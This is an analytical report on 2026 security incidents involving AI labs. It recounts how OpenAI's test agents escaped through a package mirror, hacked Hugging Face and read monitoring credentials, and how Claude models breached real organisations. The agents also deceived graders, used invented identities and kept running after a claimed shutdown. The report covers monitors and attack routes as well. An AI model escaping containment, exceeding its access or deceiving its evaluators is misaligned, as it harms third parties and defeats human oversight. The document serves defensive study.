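The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it adds to public models, to see the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The table lists the warnings described in OpenAI's later technical report.

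| Date | Warning | What staff concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open services on a network | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems | Let the run continue |
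| 5 July | An alert followed the package mirror's crash | Agents had administrator-level control of the mirror | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | The break-in might affect OpenAI's data | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | ExploitGym runs were responsible | Began stopping the runs |
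| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies were probably investigating the same attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the on-call staff traced the activity to the right source. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They may have been less worried because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the agents had gained administrator control of the package mirror the evening before, which OpenAI discovered only on 5 July.

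Staff discovered the unauthorised accounts on 5 July partly by luck. The agents had used the mirror so heavily that it crashed, and staff noticed the accounts while restoring it. An intruder who used the mirror less heavily would not have crashed it. At that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen agents use it in May and on-call staff had identified it in June.

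OpenAI's repairs closed the route that staff had found, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. But the agents found another route and were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from 5 July until 19 July, so no part of the attack set one off.

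The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in a series of actions that had played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC, about five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in the cloud. These included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, although OpenAI describes no attempt to do so.

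Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had enough information on its own to see the whole attack, and it took records from both to connect their investigations. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package mirror in its own investigation.

Cleanup was also slow. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running. A lab needs an accurate list of which models are running and where to be sure it has stopped them all.

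### The same attack from Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security system uses a language model to triage telemetry, and a link between several signals exposed the intrusion. The method worked here against an unfamiliar attacker in a real company's ordinary traffic, though controlled studies are better evidence of how reliable it is in general.

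Hugging Face's intrusion detection was too slow to keep the agents out of important systems. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters. They downloaded private source code early on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody was paged that quickly over that weekend.

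*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions, or one every 22 seconds on average. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions afterwards from the agents' own logs in a code sandbox. Its sensors may not have recorded all of them at the time, so the count may overstate how many chances it had to catch the agents.

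Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

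Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. A lab like OpenAI could use its own models without the public safeguards, but in this case those models were the intruders, so investigators would have had good reason to prefer another developer's model, run on machines the agents had never reached.

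The damage to customers seems to have been limited. Hugging Face found that five customer datasets were involved, all with names or files that suggested a connection to test questions and answers. It also found that the agents had seen some records of searches. Dubach points out that the five datasets are only the customer content involved, and that the intrusion went much further into the company's systems.

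### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is setting a common baseline for monitoring accounts and permissions, network activity and the control plane across its research environments. It is adding sensors to individual machines, tripwires, and automated programs that regularly check whether the defences still work. Software will inspect approved outgoing connections for unusual volume and signs of intruders or stolen data. OpenAI also cut off most of the research clusters' internet access, which should make any remaining connections easier to monitor.

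OpenAI now uses other models to read its agents' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. In the change most relevant to the June mistake, OpenAI expects its security, safety and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

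This rule requires staff to pause a run unless they have a reason to let it continue. On 27 June, pausing was apparently not the default. A similar rule would have required a pause that day, because staff had confirmed that the port sweep was real. It might also have saved time on 19 July. If notifying staff had taken 30 minutes and deciding another 30, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, assuming they could quickly work out which runs to stop. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once, and another to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.

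The rule will disrupt research if false alarms are common. Suppose a lab's monitor reviews a million agent runs a day and wrongly pages staff about one in 100,000, or ten runs a day. If staff can't clear two of those pages in time, two harmless experiments will stop every day, and researchers will press for a higher alert threshold. OpenAI has not published how many pages it sends or how often they lead to a pause.

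OpenAI also plans continuous red teaming by AI agents, which will try to break its defences as the systems change. Its existing security teams are making the first assessments. The agents could help test whether an AI model can be contained, because an agent built on the same model may look for the same ways out. They may be less good at imitating a human intruder who bribes an employee or phones the help desk.

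The role of outside testers in the incident is unclear. SpecterOps' continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI may not have covered the research environment. A penetration test there could well have found that many test runs shared the same credentials for the package mirror, but it would have been much less likely to find the zero-days.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By OpenAI's timeline, secrets first leaked from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have arrived before about 04:38 on 10 July. About five hours after that, the agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with each other. Pausing the agents promptly could have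 prevented that, and probably the break-in.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the programs that graded them. They sometimes tampered with their own outputs, but none of the attempts that OpenAI found changed the logs that its monitors read. In a separate preliminary test, another OpenAI model that reviews risky actions flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. With this much written evidence, a competent monitor would probably have noticed something.

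However, OpenAI makes this claim in one sentence of its own report and doesn't describe its method. The company had already studied the incident and knew what to look for, and it says hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour in old runs. Researchers who test intrusion detectors call a similar mistake data snooping. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged during the same weeks, which matters because a monitor that pages staff constantly would also have paged them before the break-in.

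A timely alert would not have guaranteed that staff stopped the tests either. In May and June, weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff learned about unauthorised internet access and the message board, but the tests continued. The new monitoring would have prevented the attack only if the new rule on pausing had also been in place and staff had followed it. To check whether staff follow the rule, OpenAI could stage escapes in ordinary test runs without warning the on-call staff, then measure how long they take to pause each run.

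Even a monitor that works perfectly on OpenAI's agents would do little against most other intruders. A person who breaks in with a stolen password produces no chain of thought to monitor, and the chain of thought of an attacker's AI agents would stay on the attacker's machines, where OpenAI can't read it. Against these intruders, OpenAI has to rely on its sensors, tripwires and limits on outgoing traffic.

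### Transcripts that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

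In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed that these were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it reached | How far it went |
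|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, in four separate runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry of software for the Python language | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company |
| An internal research model | About 9,000 scanned targets | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

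The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything. The models had used simple methods such as trying weak passwords, so an ordinary defender could have spotted the attacks. PyPI did much better, automatically removing the malicious package after about an hour. But in that hour the package ran on all 15 machines, including the security company's own malware scanner.

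Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have found the problem sooner by checking for internet connections before the tests, monitoring the logs live, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. The transcripts already contained the evidence, and an automated reviewer could have found it without being especially accurate. Six of the 141,006 runs were involved. If the reviewer had caught all six and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, people would have had to read fewer than 150 transcripts. A small team could do that in a week or two, although live monitoring would have been better for the organisations under attack.

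Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. It has promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on the firms that run tests for it. It argues that its case differed from OpenAI's because Claude got out through an open connection rather than by exploiting a flaw. The distinction is fair when judging the models, but it reflects poorly on the monitoring, since a basic network check would have revealed an open connection.

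Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes more incidents that became public in the autumn. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had invented identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model was trying to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a site where developers share code, into approving malware. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack.

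Transluce, an outside AI research lab, discovered another incident. It reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada four months earlier, on 28 May, and again on 9 June. The attempts were crude and apparently failed, and the Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. Transluce could not confidently link the agents to OpenAI, but their actions resembled those of agents it had attributed to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

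### Break-ins through suppliers

People carried out the other known break-ins, several of them through another company's software or systems. In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP distributed 84 malicious packages linked to TanStack, a widely used collection of open-source software, according to *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026). The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and stole some credentials from code repositories those employees could open.

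The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company found no sign that anyone had misused them, but it replaced them as a precaution, so everyone who used its Mac apps had to install an update. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company had been installing new protections in stages since an earlier supply-chain incident, and the two computers had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the download. OpenAI did not say how it discovered the infection.

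Braintrust, whose tools help developers test and monitor AI systems, found suspicious activity in one of its Amazon cloud accounts on 4 May 2026. The account held keys that customers used to connect to AI models. Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, reports that the company locked the account immediately and told customers to replace their keys. This warning mattered more than any alert from the customers' own systems, because an intruder with a genuine key can look like the customer.

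Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. It discovered the first on 6 October and later blamed a well-known criminal group. The intruders had used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. The company said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a small number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). This is the closest case here to the theft of model weights, although the company did not say whether anyone had copied a usable model.

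The second break-in began on 23 October, while Fireworks was still dealing with the first. Intruders got into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. Even if Fireworks had responded to the first break-in by tightening control of its own credentials, that would not necessarily have stopped intruders who came in through the provider.

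Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes software for organising notes and documents, says Fireworks first notified it of the break-ins on 2 November, nine days after the intruders reached the research machines. Notion may have had no way of knowing before then that anything was wrong. Four days after that notice, Fireworks told it that the intruders might have accessed Notion's customer data, Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there.

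Fireworks described its break-ins as part of a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. These attacks can be easier to spot than file theft, because heavy use of a model shows up on the bill. Greig cites Google security researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some companies the total still reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. A spending limit would have capped the loss even if nobody noticed the charges.

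An earlier case involved Mixpanel, an analytics company that helped OpenAI study how developers used its website. An intruder got into part of Mixpanel's systems on 9 November 2025 and exposed limited information about some OpenAI customers, according to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users*. The information did not include passwords or conversations. OpenAI said the intruder never entered its own infrastructure, so there was no intrusion for its own systems to detect.

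### Where the defences failed

The causes varied, and better detection software would have fixed only some of them.

| What went wrong | Where it happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor, or nobody checking its records | Anthropic's test runs; probably the two organisations that noticed nothing | Live monitoring of test logs; alerts on any unexpected internet connection |
| Staff misjudged an alert | OpenAI on 27 June | A rule that real attacks stop the run, even if a test caused them |
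| Paging or response was slow | Hugging Face over the weekend; OpenAI on 19 July | Automatic isolation; on-call staff with authority to act |
| The intruder was in another company's systems | Mixpanel; Fireworks' cloud provider | Giving suppliers less data; contracts that require fast warnings |
| A known protection was not yet in place | The two OpenAI computers in May | Faster installation, starting with employees who can open sensitive code |

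Collecting more telemetry would have helped most with the first problem. It would have made little difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff already had an accurate alert and the right explanation. The government services organisation that CISA tested also had alerts but largely failed to act on them. A lab can practise deciding whether to act on an alert by having testers trigger one that looks like part of an approved experiment.

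Timing probably made the third problem worse. All three of OpenAI's alerts from June and July came on a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. AI agents keep working through weekends, and human intruders may choose them deliberately. A company that pages people only during a 40-hour working week leaves the other 128 hours uncovered.

Break-ins at suppliers are the hardest for a lab to detect. The lab can inspect its own traffic to a supplier, but it can't see an intruder inside the supplier's network. It can, however, limit the data a supplier holds. If Mixpanel had stored only random user numbers, for example, the intruder would have learned much less about OpenAI's customers.

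### What companies do not disclose

These cases are public because someone chose to disclose them, often after outside pressure. OpenAI made its announcement five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and Fireworks had customers to warn. A lab that found an intruder in its own research files, with no customer data involved, would have fewer reasons to tell anyone.

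In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, according to a July 2024 report in the New York Times. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, which learned of the breach more than a year later. The executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual without links to a foreign government.

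Drawing conclusions from the lack of known thefts is risky, because labs may not notice or disclose a theft. As of November 2026, no lab or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading American model. But suppose, using invented rates, that labs notice one theft in four and disclose half of those they notice. The public would hear about one theft in eight. If three thefts had happened, there would be a 67 per cent chance that the public had heard of none of them (0.875³). The true rates could be better or worse, but nobody can tell from public reports alone whether there were no thefts or a few hidden ones.

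The known cases probably also overrepresent clumsy intruders. OpenAI's agents crashed a server, and the criminals who resell access to models run up enormous bills. A company would be less likely to notice someone who used an employee's password to copy a file slowly, so that intrusion would be less likely to appear in a public report.

In September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, of copying leading American models in a different way, by sending them millions of requests and using the answers to train their own models. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Z.AI makes GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack.

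This technique, called distillation, copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights or breaking into the lab's network. The agencies say the companies obtained billions of tokens. Five billion tokens of English text take up about 20 GB, which would be hard to notice at a service that sends out 1 TB a day. Help Net Security lists other signs the agencies recommend looking for, such as accounts that never go idle, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. To spot these signs, a lab has to monitor its paying customers as well as its own network.

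## Why do well-resourced attackers still get through?

The best argument for relying on detection is that an intruder who wants a lab's weights usually has to complete several steps, and the defenders need to notice only one. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the defenders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice the intruder 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Yet state-backed groups have spent months or years inside organisations that take security seriously, including US government departments and a leading security company.

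### What the ten-step calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that detections are independent, but whatever hides one step may also hide the others. In the table, some intruders can avoid every sensor and the rest are easier to catch, which keeps the average chance of noticing a step at 20 per cent.

| Intruders who avoid every sensor | Chance of noticing each step by the others | Chance of noticing an intruder |
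|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 29% | 68% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

A lab that tested its sensors one step at a time would measure the same 20 per cent in every row, so it could not tell which row it was in. Adding more sensors of the same kind helps only against intruders who were already visible. To catch the rest, the lab needs records from a different source, such as the network around a machine that can't run EDR.

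An alarm also has to come early enough for defenders to act. If responding takes as long as four of the ten steps, only alarms from the first six are useful, and the chance of stopping the theft falls to 74 per cent. Insiders need fewer steps. If an insider needs only three, the chance of noticing them is 49 per cent, even if every alarm comes in time.

A state can also try again. If each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one of ten attempts goes unnoticed is 69 per cent. The real figure should be lower, because a detected attempt would normally make the lab more alert, but a patient attacker can wait a year and return with different tools.

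### Five intrusions and how they came to light

Governments and security companies have linked the first four operations below to Russia or China. Nobody has publicly confirmed who was behind the fifth.

| Operation | Time before discovery | Who noticed | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Almost two years at the supplier, about nine months at customers | FireEye, a security company among the victims | A second phone registered to an employee's account |
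| Volt Typhoon, since 2021 or earlier | At least five years at some victims, over 300 days at one utility | The FBI, in the utility's case | Not disclosed |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | About a month | The US State Department | An unfamiliar program reading mailboxes |
| BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025 | 393 days on average | Google's investigators, in many cases | No common signal disclosed |
| US intelligence agencies, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Apparently the agencies | Not disclosed |

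In the SolarWinds operation, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to widely used network management software. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the code could wait up to two weeks before doing anything. FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 because its staff asked an employee about a new phone on his account and he said it wasn't his. About six months earlier, the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running the same software. According to later press reports, the department called in outside experts and the software's maker, but they did not find the cause, and the operation continued for months.

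Storm-0558, a Chinese group, obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, the group's forged tokens passed as valid logins, and it used them to read email at 22 organisations. State Department staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unexpected program read mailboxes. The rule relied on detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences. Even with the rule, the group took about 60,000 emails from the department. Microsoft later gave more customers access to the logs, but it never established how the group had got the key.

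US agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon had stayed in some networks for at least five years. The group's reliance on ordinary Windows tools helps explain how it stayed so long. The agencies believe it is preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis. An intruder with that aim can wait quietly and has little reason to send out large amounts of data. A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned about its intruders from an FBI phone call in November 2023.

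BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that a group with suspected links to China installed on network appliances and on servers that host virtual machines. Many of these devices can't run EDR. The victims included law firms and technology companies, and many had already deleted the logs that would have shown how the group got in. In one case, the intruders installed a new copy after the victim had begun to investigate, and set it to stay silent for months. Removing the malware found through an alert may therefore leave the intruder inside.

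The November 2026 breach exposed unclassified information from a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies used to analyse public material. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reports that some people familiar with the case believe the hackers used an AI tool called ARTEX and see early signs that point to China. Anyone could download ARTEX, so its use is weak evidence of who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* notes that the press accounts don't explain how the hackers got in or establish whether they copied anything. Although the agencies are well funded, the breach provides little evidence of how well they detect intruders.

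### What dwell-time statistics leave out

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent of cases, and the attackers did in the other 14 per cent. Attackers who announce themselves mostly want a ransom, while a spy has no reason to reveal the intrusion.

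The overall median doesn't show how much longer spies go undetected than criminals. Endigest, which publishes automated summaries of technical articles, puts the average at 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities. The victim's own detection also matters. According to longform.social, the median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them. Some of that difference may come from the intruders, since victims can find noisy ones more quickly.

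These figures cover only intrusions that have been discovered. If investigators only ever find 60 of every 100 intrusions, the median dwell time for all 100 would be longer than the dwell time in about five-sixths of the known cases. The undiscovered share is probably higher for state-backed groups, which try harder to hide. RAND says most such groups persist for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

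A lab should therefore not plan around 14 days. Copying a 1 TB model at the egress limit of 100 kB/s discussed earlier would take 116 days, which is shorter than the average espionage case in Endigest's summary and less than a third of the BRICKSTORM average.

### The routes that tests leave out

RAND's 2024 report estimates how likely attackers of each grade are to succeed with each of its 38 attack vectors. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives some of these scores and shows whether an ordinary penetration test would cover each vector.

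| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | In an ordinary test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Find and use a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Rarely, because it takes too long |
| Draw on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Attack through a supplier's service or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | No, unless the supplier agrees |
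| Bribe an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Place a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Get hold of devices kept elsewhere, such as at home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Get physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Only if the contract adds it |

RAND gives its top score to 2 of the 38 routes for OC3 attackers, 9 for OC4 and 20 for OC5. An attacker with 20 promising routes can choose one the lab has neglected. But the scores assume an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), and RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the chance of stealing a model from a leading lab should be considerably lower. The scores are also rough averages of expert opinions, and the experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5.

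Valid credentials are the easiest of these routes to test, and devices without sensors are harder. RAND doesn't score them separately, and a contract may list a network appliance as a target without anyone checking whether the lab could detect an intruder on it. A lab could ask testers to spend a few days working only from such a device.

A penetration tester with 20 days will usually look for known flaws and mistakes first, because these are quicker to find than zero-days. A state agency may already have a suitable zero-day from an earlier operation. RAND warns that estimates of what an attack would cost from scratch can therefore mislead, because reusing an existing tool against one more target costs much less. Defenses that raise the cost of a zero-day to $500,000 would not necessarily deter an agency that already has one.

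Most penetration testing contracts exclude suppliers and cloud providers because a lab can legally authorise an attack on its own systems but not on Microsoft's or its cloud provider's. The victims of Storm-0558 could have passed a penetration test the week before the intrusion, because the stolen key and the flaw the attackers used were both Microsoft's. Employees' own devices raise a similar problem. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, in which the intruder exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

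No reputable testing firm will bribe or blackmail a client's staff. An assumed-breach test can show what a bribed employee could reach, but not whether an employee would accept the money or report the offer. For model weights, RAND's experts thought only OC3 attackers and above had a good chance of succeeding with bribery. For algorithmic secrets, the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, even amateurs. That difference makes sense, because a researcher can give away an idea in conversation, but model weights are far too large to pass on that way.

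Physical tests normally cover the lab's own buildings. A tester might follow an employee through a door or leave a device under a desk, but would not burgle the employee's home. Devices that give an intruder control of a computer are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can do this.

Each exclusion has a good reason, but together they leave untested many of the routes on which OC4 and OC5 attackers have the greatest advantage. The lab needs other ways to assess those routes, such as reviewing a supplier's design or assuming that an employee has been bribed and checking what he could take.

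### When the intruder is faster than the response

Some intruders rely on speed. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI tool that a developer had published in July for authorised penetration tests. It is not related to ARTEMIS, the research agent discussed earlier. ARTEX connects AI agents to an outside language model and can find targets, exploit flaws and steal credentials with little human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Its noisy traffic may set off alerts, but defenders have little time to coordinate a response.

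IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) points out that three hours is the fastest case the FBI reported, not an average. It covers only the time to privileged access, so stealing a large model would take longer. Even so, it changes the ten-step calculation. The next table assumes ten equal steps, a 20 per cent chance of an alarm at the end of each, and defenders who must finish responding before the last step ends.

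| Time the intruder takes | Response takes 2 hours | Response takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 87% | 87% |
| 3 hours | 49% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 49% |

A faster response makes no difference here against a slow intruder, but in many labs it would help more than better sensors against a fast one. The alarms a hurried intruder sets off also help. If an alarm goes off at half of all steps, a lab with a two-hour response would stop a three-hour attack about 88 per cent of the time. Isolating machines automatically would help most against this kind of attacker, although it would interrupt some research.

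Groups that break into companies now hand over their access to ransomware groups much faster. The handoff took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, according to Endigest's summary of Mandiant's report. A low-severity alert about the original break-in could therefore become urgent before an analyst has opened it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how well AI models attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range has 32 steps. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) an average of 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. *The AI Security Landscape*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, says a version of GPT-5.5 later solved one of the institute's complex ranges too. The Forum is an industry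 body whose members include the makers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

These ranges had no active defenders, and triggering alerts carried no penalty. The results therefore show that a model can connect many steps into one attack, but not that it could do so undetected or finish before defenders shut it out. A more useful test for a lab would add working sensors and an on-call team, then record which steps the team noticed and whether it acted before the last one.

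### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

AI reduces the number of skilled people an attack needs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including large technology companies and government agencies. The group had told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* by Paul, Weiss.

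A small group with a good model may now be able to match the hacking skills of a state-backed team. If AI did 85 per cent of the work of an OC4 operation's 100 people, 15 could do the rest, which is close to the ten at OC3. This comparison exaggerates the change, because OC4 attackers also have legal protection, intercepted communications and people who recruit spies, which a small group can't easily buy. Even so, a lab that prepares only for criminals as they were in 2024 will underestimate what they can do now.

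Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using its service, so an AI provider may notice an attack that the victims miss. This protection disappears if attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, and weakens if they use a provider that doesn't look for attacks. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. These models were fairly cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when the attacker described the work as penetration testing.

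FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024) reported that American officials, speaking before these tools existed, argued that AI still gave defenders a decided advantage. They cited uses such as sorting through large amounts of threat intelligence and writing warnings faster. One stronger, more recent reason is that a lab running an AI tester on its own network can give it source code that outsiders don't have.

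The ARTEX attacks partly support this view. The South Korean financial institutions that lost data on about 67,000 people lacked basic protections such as a second login factor. CrowdStrike says a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The known success rate is therefore under 5 per cent, although some victims may not have noticed. Amazon also recorded agents on its decoy systems that it thinks were probably running on ARTEX, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Decoys can work against AI agents because an agent that tries everything will eventually try a decoy.

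Several reports of the largest ARTEX attack overstate the tool's success by describing more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise as breached. IBTimes UK explains that this number counts attempted sign-ins. According to iAfrica, the security firm Huntress found at least 162 customers compromised, which is still a large number from one supplier.

Low success rates are less reassuring for a lab that is the group's main target. Agents are good at finding things people have forgotten. UA.News' *FBI: Artex AI tool could breach systems in under three hours* reports that ARTEX found a credential for an outside service that the security company Barracuda had left active after it stopped working with the supplier. The credential gave access to stores of customers' passwords and keys. Barracuda's logs were not detailed enough to rule out that the attackers had used them, so the company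 replaced every customer's credentials.

Nevo argues in his essay for IFP, an American think tank, that attackers can adopt new AI tools faster than defenders. A hacker can try a tool the day it comes out, while a company has to evaluate it, approve it and install it on important systems without breaking them. Labs should be quicker than most companies because they build the models. Over time, AI may favour a lab over its attackers if the lab takes days to fix the flaws its agents find, but may favour the attackers if it takes months. AI is much less useful against the threat of a bribed employee or a compromised cloud provider.

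### Can any lab reach SL5?

RAND's plan for stopping OC5 attackers depends mainly on leaving them fewer ways in. Under SL5, weights that are not in commercial use stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the site unsupervised, and software and hardware come only from the lab itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Staff do not connect outside devices to that network, even to fix an urgent fault.

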